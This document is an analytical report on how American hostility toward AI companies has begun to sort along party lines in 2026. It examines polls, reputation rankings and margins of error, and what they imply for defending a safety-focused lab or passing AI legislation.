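# Partisan hostility toward AI companies and its consequences for AI policy

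## The companies, the parties and the polls

Most Americans distrust the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 that distrust has begun to divide along party lines. Political scientists call this partisan sorting, which means that people's views on an issue increasingly match their party, whether or not overall opinion changes.

The division matters partly because these companies now deal constantly with the federal government, and the dealings can go badly. If a government punishes an AI company for the safety limits it sets on its own products, members of Congress, competitors, customers and voters could all come to its defense, but in most cases they would have to sacrifice something to do so. Those willing to make some sacrifice to stop the punishment form a defending coalition. According to one argument, a company known for its safety limits would find no such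 coalition, because the administration's opponents dislike AI companies too. The company would then keep its limits only as long as whichever administration is in power tolerated them, and anyone who wanted the limits to last would have to get them written into law.

A second argument also raises doubts about the law. Large bills usually need some votes from both parties. If AI safety becomes one party's cause, legislators in the other party have a reason to vote against such bills or change them to hurt their opponents.

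### AI labs and the government

An AI lab, or AI company, is a firm that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. These models are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and code, and can then write, program, analyse or carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are leading American examples of such firms. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, they are called "frontier labs" because they build the most advanced systems. Journalists often use the term, though "lab" can mislead, since these are large companies that sell products.

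All four have safety staff and rules against misuse, so those alone do not make a lab safety-focused. A safety-focused lab makes limits on dangerous uses of its models part of its public identity and accepts commercial or political losses to keep them. Anthropic is the standard example. In April 2026 it limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security holes in software, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A company that holds back a product gives up sales. The label describes what a company promises and gives up, and does not prove that its models are safer than a rival's. People may also dislike AI or the industry and still think well of one firm in it.

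Federal agencies buy access to these labs' AI models, and when a lab's terms of sale forbid some use, the ban applies to the government too. Officials have reason to resent that. In May 2026, the White House was considering an order to bar companies from interfering with the government's use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), an online reference site.

The government also regulates the labs, so far mostly by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a Commerce Department testing centre examine their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. President Trump's order of June 2026 invites labs to submit their most advanced models for testing before release but disclaims any power to require a licence. In the autumn the White House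 added a nonbinding safety accord with the labs and a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's new official name for AI. The task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December its chairs and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The labs have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

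All of this gives officials many occasions to be displeased with a company, though none of it amounts to a licensing law. The testers' independence from the president also matters. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The government can also be an opponent. In 2026 the Trump administration took action against Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still joined other executives in meeting Trump over the voluntary accord in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), and the company took part in the December meeting on deadlines. A lab in that position can hardly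 assume that it could refuse a "voluntary" request without consequences, and The Decoder raised the same doubt about the June order.

### Who holds power in December 2026

The Republican administration broadly supports the industry. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It also lists a December 2025 executive order aimed at state laws that the White House regards as obstructing national AI policy. In September 2026, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

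The administration is more divided than those statements suggest. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes rival camps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, told Curi that the president and his officials agree that "we need to win". The administration can therefore favour the industry as a whole while some of its officials regard one company in it as an adversary.

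Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January 2027, when Democrats take over both after winning the November midterm elections. Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by 4 December, with two races still uncalled (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (ABC News, 2026, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats*).

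The election result should not be read as a verdict on AI companies. ABC News attributes it to anger over prices, the Iran war and corruption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects strong AI legislation to follow but thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

*Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, lists the new majority's planned bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm, and the electricity costs of data centres. Democrats also intend to question AI executives in committee and to scrutinise companies including Anthropic. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and SpaceX to account for their security practices and for unintended actions by their AI tools. A lab at odds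 with a Republican president therefore cannot assume that the Democratic Congress will support it.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats must win over four Republicans. Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Hashim thinks Trump may sign a bill that he would have refused a year ago, and an analyst quoted by AsiaOne suggests attaching AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Either way, much depends on what Republican legislators think their own voters want, and they look at polls to find out.

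### Reading a poll by party

A June 2026 survey shows most of what can go wrong in a poll. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the answers of 1,007 likely voters by party, age, race and other traits. Its sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), is an advocacy group that favours government safeguards on AI.

A poll's result can depend on whether it covers all adults, registered voters or likely voters, meaning those the pollster expects to vote. In the AIPI survey, 95% of respondents said they had voted in 2024, though only about two in three eligible Americans did. People who vote regularly tend to be older, and older respondents were more concerned about AI, with 49% of those aged 65 or over "mostly concerned" against 27% of those under 35. A poll of all adults would probably have found less concern. Likely voters may still be the better group to ask when predicting how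 a senator will behave.

Party labels also depend on how pollsters classify independents who lean toward a party. About three in ten AIPI respondents called themselves independents or something else. When AIPI asked which way they leaned, 29% said toward the Democrats, 33% toward the Republicans and 38% toward neither. Counting the leaners as independents gives 35% Democrats and 34% Republicans, while counting them with the parties gives about 44% each and leaves 12% with neither. Both practices are acceptable, but they put different people in each party, so the partisan gap (the percentage-point difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view) can differ between two polls for that reason alone.

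Wording can matter more than either. AIPI asked respondents to choose between no regulation of AI and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems, and 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was instead "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety measures, support for the ban fell to 21%. Many respondents wanted some regulation, and in the first question only the ban offered any. A headline that 63% of voters want to ban stronger AI would therefore badly mislead readers about public opinion, even though it matches the first result.

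One-sided statements also inflate agreement. When AIPI asked whether there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and Congress should address it, 84% agreed. The question included no counterargument and combined two issues, whether the risk is serious and whether Congress should act. A question about government safety testing that included an argument on each side drew 59% support.

Sponsors usually influence a poll by choosing its questions, their order and what to publish, and they seldom need to tamper with the numbers. If AIPI asked its questions in the order of the published document, respondents read about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control before being asked whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. Polls that AI companies pay for call for the same caution, because an industry sponsor could as easily begin with medical discoveries.

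Then there is chance. Pew Research Center describes the margin of sampling error as the "penalty" in precision for not talking to everyone. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin for a simple random sample of *n* people, when opinion splits evenly, is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For all 1,007 respondents this gives 3.1 points. The survey included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, and the smaller numbers give margins of about 5.2 and 5.3 points. A partisan gap carries the uncertainty of both groups. Their errors are independent and will partly cancel, so the two margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

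$$\sqrt{5.2^2 + 5.3^2} \approx 7.4$$

A gap smaller than roughly 7 points could therefore be an accident of who happened to answer.

Weighting, which counts some answers more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the electorate, raises that figure. Only 55 of AIPI's respondents were Hispanic, 5.5% of the sample, while the weighted results treat Hispanic voters as 11%. Each of those 55 people therefore counted about double, so an unusual answer from one of them distorted the results more. AIPI states a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole survey, compared with 3.1 without weighting. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same 4.2-point margin. If weighting widens the margin by the same proportion within each party, the threshold for a partisan gap rises from 7.4 points to about 10. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample and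 web panels usually consist of volunteers.

| AIPI question, June 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 5% | 81% | 76 | Yes |
| Prefer a ban on stronger AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 | Yes |
| "Mostly concerned" about AI | 40% | 28% | 12 | Yes, narrowly |
| Support government safety testing of models | 56% | 65% | 9 | Only if one ignores weighting |
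| Support formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% | 2 | No |

The clear gaps between the parties on AI were a fraction of the 76-point gap on Trump, a thoroughly partisan question. Republicans were more in favour of safety testing than Democrats, perhaps because the question presented testing as something the federal government, then under a Republican president, was already doing. But that gap was 9 points, so it is hard to be sure the difference is real.

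AIPI asked 25 questions about AI. Even if the parties agreed completely, about one question in twenty would show a "significant" gap at the 95% level, so a single surprising result deserves suspicion. Claims that a gap has grown need stronger evidence, because they compare two gaps, each with its own error. Between two surveys of this size and design, a partisan gap would have to widen by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Smaller shifts can be real, but establishing them takes larger samples or many polls that move the same way.

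## What people object to: AI itself, the industry, its leaders or one company

In the AI questions in that table, AIPI asked voters about the technology and rules for it, not about AI companies. Someone can worry about the technology and want the rules without disliking OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument that a punished lab would find no defenders holds only if people also dislike AI companies, and dislike the punished company about as much as the rest.

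Polls measure opinions of four different things: AI itself, the companies that build it as a group, the executives who run those companies, and a particular company such as OpenAI. Hostility means an unfavourable judgement of any of these. Fear of a consequence, such as losing a job, can contribute to hostility but is not the same thing. Wanting regulation is not hostility either, since most people want safety rules for aircraft and still fly.

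### The technology

One of the worst results for AI comes from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026. Only 26% viewed AI positively, while 46% viewed it negatively. Angelo (2026) notes in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* that only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings. President Trump and the immigration enforcement agency ICE both had better ones.

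Seven months later, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a more even split. In this survey, which the progressive polling project Navigator Research ran from 1 to 5 October, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. The negative share was almost the same as in NBC's poll, but 9% of Navigator's sample took neither side, compared with 28% of NBC's. Some of the higher favourable share may therefore come from people who leaned toward AI when pressed for an answer, rather than from people who had been won over. Only a month earlier, Navigator had found 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable, so either many people hold these opinions loosely or the polls are noisy.

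Following one question over time is a safer way to measure the trend. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The figures were nearly the same a year earlier, at 50%, 10% and 38%.

More people express concern when asked about specific dangers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults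 think AI is developing too fast*).

A survey of 1,048 adults that the polling firm Morning Consult ran on 6 May found less alarm. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) lists the share who agreed with each of 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements about American AI companies. Only 20% agreed that there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation, and 31% agreed that the companies were moving too fast. Quinnipiac polled after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may explain some of the gap between its 73% and Morning Consult's 20%. The wording probably explains more, because it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that something could happen than to agree that the danger is real.

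Answers also depend on whether people are asked about AI's effects on them personally or its effects in general. In a June 2026 poll described in YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 17% expected AI's effects to be mostly or entirely positive, but 37% expected AI to be good for them personally, against 35% who expected it to be bad. YouGov has seen the same pattern on many other topics. Expectations also vary by use. In a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, described in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 17% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next ten years and 42% expected it to be bad, but 57% expected it to help medical research.

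### The companies and the people who run them

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Much of the fear of AI is therefore fear of whoever controls it, and the public thinks poorly of the companies that control it.

For the largest survey on this point, Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, paid YouGov to question 51,993 people aged 16 or over in November and December 2025. The survey found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%.

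An AI company would normally want its industry to look trusted, which makes the result more believable. However, Anthropic asks for regulation, and its announcement of the results also promotes its proposals for mandatory independent safety testing. Low trust in the industry strengthens the case for those proposals. This is no reason to doubt the 15%, but it may explain why Anthropic chose to ask about decisions. Someone can be happy with a company's product and still not want the company to decide the future of the technology.

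Morning Consult asked instead whether institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14, the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no. Large tech companies scored −18 and the federal government −28. So AI companies ranked below the federal government in Anthropic's survey but above it in Morning Consult's. One possible reason is that people think elected officials have more right than businesses to make the rules, regardless of how well they think officials use AI.

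This matters for the argument about defenders because a voter who watches the government punish a lab has to judge both of them, and a voter who dislikes AI companies may dislike the government too.

People view the executives no more favorably than the companies. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Morning Consult's list of statements again produced a less negative result. Just 12% agreed that the leaders were generally credible and trustworthy and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Quinnipiac's 74% probably includes both people who actively distrust the executives and people who see no reason to trust strangers.

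Most leaders of AI companies are little known to the public. Pollsters usually ask about them as a group, as YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) did in November with a question about "the leaders of major AI companies" that named nobody. In January, Morning Consult asked about 1,800 people for their opinions of particular executives, in a poll for Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Of those polled, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, while 26% viewed him favourably and 30% unfavourably. Only 18% had no opinion of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whom 33% viewed favourably and 49% unfavourably.

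Altman's unfavourable share is smaller than Zuckerberg's largely because fewer people have an opinion of him. Among people who had a view, 53% disliked Altman and 60% disliked Zuckerberg, a gap of 7 points, compared with 19 among all respondents.

### Companies by name

Some of the companies are even less well known. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Caltech researchers Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters between 13 and 20 March which companies on a list they had heard of. The list included an invented company, Moros, to catch people who tick everything. Only 1.8% said they had heard of it, so the other answers are probably honest.

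At least 92% of voters had heard of each of the five established giants: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. The figure was 74% for OpenAI, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for Elon Musk's xAI. Most voters did not recognise Anthropic's name even though it was in the news. Earlier that month, the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from defence systems and from contractors' work on them.

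Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic and 10 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI, but the two groups were about equally likely to have heard of the five giants. The researchers did not ask where people had heard of the companies. News of the Pentagon dispute may have reached more Democrats, but education probably contributed too. Voters with postgraduate degrees, who lean Democratic, were 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with a high school education or less.

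People can have heard of a company without having an opinion of it. When Morning Consult asked adults in March and April whether they trusted AI brands to do the right thing, 73% had no opinion of Anthropic, 80% of xAI and 44% of OpenAI.

The people who did have opinions rated the named brands more favorably than the public rated "AI companies". More people trusted Anthropic (17%) than distrusted it (9%), and the average net score for ten leading AI brands in April was +8.5. The two questions differ, since one was about doing the right thing and the other about using AI responsibly, so the difference between −14 and +8.5 is not a valid measurement. Still, people often dislike a group but make exceptions for its members, as Americans do when they complain about Congress and re-elect their own representative.

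Suppose one of the 73% hears that the government has punished Anthropic. The news story says Anthropic is an AI company, and they may know nothing else about it. Any judgement they make then has to draw on what they already think of AI companies in general, and perhaps of the government. In this sense a little-known company inherits its industry's reputation, which matters less as people learn about the company itself.

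The argument that a lab suffers for its industry's unpopularity is an inference from how few people know the companies. A pollster could test it directly by describing the same invented firm to half of a sample as an AI company and to the other half as a software company. If the ratings were similar, the argument would be much weaker.

Several kinds of information can set a company apart:

- **A well-known parent.** Meta AI was the only brand on which most people who do not use AI had an opinion. Laughlin thinks Facebook is the likely reason.
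- **A bad reputation of its own.** Few people know xAI, but 37% of those who do distrust it, which makes it the fifth most distrusted of more than 3,000 brands that Morning Consult tracks. The average for AI brands is 25.5%.
- **A product people like.** Google's Gemini gained 6 points of net trust in the year to April 2026, while seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust. Laughlin's report does not establish that the product was the cause, but the only other gains, by Anthropic and Apple Intelligence, were under 1.5 points each.
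- **A political choice.** After OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon in February, people uninstalled its ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate overnight, according to Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026). That was a sharp reaction to one company, though a rate of uninstalls does not tell us what share of users left.

Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon was also a political choice, yet its net trust rose by only 1.4 points over the year to April, when most people still had no opinion of the company. The change in trust doesn't show whether the dispute made voters willing to defend Anthropic.

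Becoming better known would not necessarily help a lab. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 13 points more likely than those over 65 to have heard of OpenAI, but Generation Z had the lowest net trust in AI brands of any age group, at 4.1. Greater familiarity can also divide opinion of a lab by party. Republicans gave OpenAI a reputation score 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026, according to Axios (2026).

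### The daily user who wants regulation

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She also told the Associated Press that the government was going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want", and she wants it to protect children and privacy (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Her criticism of the companies and the government may not amount to hostility to AI itself.

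She finds the technology useful, but she worries about its effect on children and thinks the industry has too much freedom. A pollster would class her as a supporter based on her use of AI and might class her as a critic based on her views on regulation, but neither label would be right. We can't tell from her remarks what she thinks of the company that makes her chatbot, and she could distrust it thoroughly and still use the chatbot.

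Many voters use AI and also want a plan to regulate it. In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, a March 2026 poll published by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, Harbath found that 53% of voters used an AI tool at least weekly and 81% thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. These figures add up to 134%, so at least 34% of voters must be in both groups.

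Most heavy users of AI want the government involved in it, even though they have the most to lose from rules that slow it down. Anthropic's survey included 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and at home, a group that makes up about 6% of Americans. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, and were much less inclined to slow or stop AI. Even so, 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

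Americans are using AI more but not trusting it more. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had never used AI fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%.

People can use AI products and still have reason to want AI companies regulated. A teacher can check a worksheet made by a chatbot before she hands it out, so using it for that takes little trust, but she cannot check what the company does with her pupils' data or how carefully it tests its next model. Rules on both would let her keep using the product without taking the company's word.

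Her position also complicates the argument about who would defend a lab, because she would have a practical reason to object to a government penalty that made her chatbot worse or unavailable, whatever she thought of its maker. She would have no such reason if the penalty affected only defence contractors.

### What both parties share

Party gaps in these attitudes vary widely, and the smallest and largest both appear in 2026 surveys about risk. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found Democrats and Republicans almost equally likely to think AI at least somewhat risky for society. In a September poll by The Economist and YouGov, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call AI's risks "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

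| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Worried that AI will displace jobs | Anthropic | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Government should be involved in AI | Anthropic | 79% | 68% | 11 |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% | 18 |
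| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The gap between the parties tends to be wider when questions measure stronger views. Anthropic set a low bar, counting anyone who flagged job loss as a concern and was at least "somewhat worried" about it, and by that measure job loss was the top fear in both parties. When Annenberg asked employed people about their own jobs, the parties were 18 points apart. Republicans seem about as likely as Democrats to expect AI to take jobs, but less afraid that it will take their own.

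Republican majorities on the pace of AI and on regulation are also small. Annenberg's margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for Republicans alone, so although it found 53% of Republicans in favor, the true share could easily be slightly under half. That result would give a Republican senator less reason to vote for a strict bill than a headline about "majorities of both parties" suggests.

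In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, and on promoting innovation. Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China. The parties disagreed about these issues long before AI, so a bill that relies on any of them is likely to provoke the same disagreement.

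## How Democrats and Republicans changed places on tech companies

In most 2026 surveys, Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans and more supportive of regulating it. Five years earlier, Republicans were more worried, and many of them also had a political quarrel with Silicon Valley. A headline such as "Democrats turn against AI" could describe several different changes in opinion, which political scientists call by separate terms.

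### Gap, sorting and polarisation

A partisan gap is the difference between the parties' opinions at one moment. Partisan sorting is a change over time, in which party and opinion come to match more closely. Polarisation is also a change over time, in which people move from the middle to opposite extremes, whichever party they belong to.

Imagine 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, with half of each party hostile to AI companies at the start.

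| | Hostile Democrats | Hostile Republicans | Hostile voters in total | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 | 0 points |
| Opinion sorts | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 | 40 points |
| Hostility rises | 70 | 70 | 140 of 200 | 0 points |
| Both happen | 90 | 50 | 140 of 200 | 40 points |

If opinion sorts by party, the overall level of hostility stays the same, but a voter's party becomes a fair guide to their opinion. If hostility instead rises equally in both parties, the overall level rises and a voter's party doesn't help predict their opinion.

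The table can't show polarisation because it counts every voter as either hostile or not. Suppose each party has 100 voters, of whom 20 hate the companies, 20 admire them and 60 have mixed feelings. If 30 of those 60 came to hate the companies and the other 30 came to admire them, each party would be split evenly between the extremes, so opinion would have polarised without any partisan gap.

Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, calls sorting and polarisation "logically independent". He imagines 100 Democrats, of whom 70 are liberal and 30 conservative, 100 Republicans, of whom 70 are conservative and 30 liberal, and 100 moderate independents. If the conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans switch parties, the parties are perfectly sorted, but the country still has 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives. Fiorina thinks American voters have sorted in this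 way, though less completely, over several decades. Levendusky (2009), in *The Partisan Sort*, agrees that as party leaders moved further apart, most voters brought their party and their views into line with each other, and only a small minority became more extreme.

Other scholars see more division. Mason (2015) notes that scholars disagreed about whether polarisation existed, and argues that sorting itself makes people angrier with the other party than their disagreements on issues would explain. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue that some partisans have polarised over the past twenty years, across whole areas of policy rather than one issue at a time. If they are right, views on AI could become part of a set of opinions that partisans already hold.

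When distrust of tech companies rises in both parties, legislators on both sides have more reason to act on AI. But if it rises in one party and falls in the other, the national level of distrust can stay the same while legislators in the party where it fell have less reason to act.

### Republican anger at the platforms

In the late 2010s, the loudest complaints about technology companies came from conservatives and were about content moderation, the decisions by which social media companies remove, label or demote posts. Many conservatives believed that platforms moderated their side more harshly. In a Pew Research Center survey covered in Axios' *72% of Americans think social media sites intentionally censor political views* (2018), 54% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats thought it "very likely" that platforms deliberately censored political views the platforms found objectionable. About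 two in three Republicans also thought the major technology companies favoured liberal views over conservative ones.

In 2020, 90% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely that social media platforms censored political viewpoints, up from 85% two years earlier, while 59% of Democrats did, according to Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020). The parties also disagreed about whether platforms should flag inaccurate posts, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints*. Conservatives' best-known example of perceived censorship came in January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol.

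Pew asked people what they thought the platforms did, which does not directly measure hostility. A Democrat could believe that Twitter suppressed certain views and approve of it. Among Republicans, though, the belief accompanied a wider irritation at companies that took political positions. According to Axios' *More companies viewed as liberal as public sentiment shifts* (2024), Republicans were five times as likely as Democrats to lower their opinion of a company that took up social causes.

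Opinion started to shift before Trump returned to office. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024) found that most Republicans still thought the major companies had a liberal bias, but that a growing share of Democrats believed social media companies censored political views and had too much influence in politics. Pew also found that the share of Republicans who thought social media was bad for the country had fallen from 78% in 2020 to 71%. So the date most accounts give for the reversal, 2024, is approximate.

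Democrats and Republicans changed places on some companies sooner than on others. Tesla fell from 8th in the annual Axios Harris reputation survey in 2021 to 63rd in 2024 and 95th in 2025. By 2025, Republicans had a higher opinion of Elon Musk's companies than Democrats did, a difference Axios (2025) attributes to his political activism.

Conservatives' old grievance against tech companies was about social networks, so it applies to only some AI companies. Meta and Google ran large platforms then and train AI models now, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no platform for conservatives to resent.

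### The Axios Harris reputation scores

The best-known evidence that the parties have changed places on AI companies comes from a ranking that the news outlet Axios and the polling firm Harris publish together. In December 2025 Harris asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst, and the 100 companies named most often made the list. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026 Harris asked 18,523 other people to rate listed companies they knew at least somewhat.

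Each company's Reputation Quotient combines the answers into a single score covering several qualities, including trust, character, business trajectory and relevance. Axios (2026) describes relevance as how meaningful and present a company is in society. Trader Joe's, a grocery chain, had the highest score in 2025, at 82.1. Democrats gave it 82.9 and Republicans 81.1, a difference of 1.8 points (Axios, 2026).

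These points are differences between average scores, not percentages of voters, so a 12-point difference in reputation does not mean that 12% more Democrats dislike a company. The score also combines several qualities. If Democrats rated OpenAI lower than Republicans did on character but higher on relevance, the total would understate their disagreement about character.

OpenAI ranked 68th overall. Republicans rated it 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic ranked 15th, with a gap of only 1 point between the parties. Axios also reports widening gaps for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs Harris, said that Big Tech had been "more left, more progressive" for a decade, and that AI firms other than Anthropic had since moved to the right. In separate surveys in April and May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of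 AI had become more positive over the past year, while 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

OpenAI's twelve-point difference between the parties was about five times the average among the ten highest-rated companies. That average was 2.3 points, down from 2.55 a year earlier, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because a company that one party dislikes seldom reaches the top ten, although Nvidia ranked fourth while its difference was growing.

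Harris and Axios both report 325 respondents per company, far fewer than the 18,523 people surveyed. Axios writes that each person rated three companies on seven dimensions, while The Harris Poll (2026) says two companies on six dimensions. Harris's version fits the 325 figure better, because two ratings per person spread over 100 companies would give about 370 respondents per company, while three would give about 556.

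If a third of OpenAI's 325 raters were Democrats and a third Republicans, each party's score rests on about 108 people. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess but a reasonable one for scores of this kind. The margin of error on the difference between the parties is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{108}+\frac{20^2}{108}} \approx 5.3$$

A change between two years has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, or about 10 if weighting inflates it as much as it did in the AIPI poll. OpenAI's 11-point change is probably real, but it exceeds that margin by only about 1 to 3.5 points.

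Harris also revised its formula in 2026, removing growth, innovation, values and good causes, and adding relevance. Scores under the old and new formulas differ by only 0.1 points on average, but an average over 100 companies can hide larger differences for a firm known mainly for innovation, and it does not show how the revision affected the gap between parties. Some of OpenAI's 11 points could therefore come from the new formula. However, Harris describes a steady reversal across technology companies since 2024, which a single revision in 2026 would not produce.

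Anthropic's result needs the most care because this report's main test case depends on opinion of that company. Only people who knew Anthropic could rate it. Fewer than half of voters had heard of it in March, and those who had were more likely to be Democrats and to have postgraduate degrees, so its 15th place reflects the views of an unusual group. With a margin of error of 5 points or more, a measured difference of 1 point could be a real difference of 6. The ratings ended on 3 March, and most came before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The survey therefore doesn't show whether Republicans turned against the company afterwards or Democrats rallied to it.

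Harris suggests that AI may become an issue on which companies cannot stay neutral, as diversity programmes were a few years ago. Harris sells reputation tracking to companies that worry about this, so its forecast deserves more suspicion than its reputation scores.

### What Pew's surveys add

Pew Research Center sells no such product, and it has asked large random samples the same questions for years. Since 2021, it has asked whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited. More recently, it has also asked how confident people are that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly, which is closer to a question about hostility toward AI companies.

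The table's figures for concern come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and its figures for confidence come from *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Both sources count independents who lean toward a party as members of it. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate because it is based on the gap of about 15 points that Tech Brew (2025) reports for that year.

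| Pew question | Years | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 to 2023 | 31% to 46% | about 46% to 59% | 37% to 52% |
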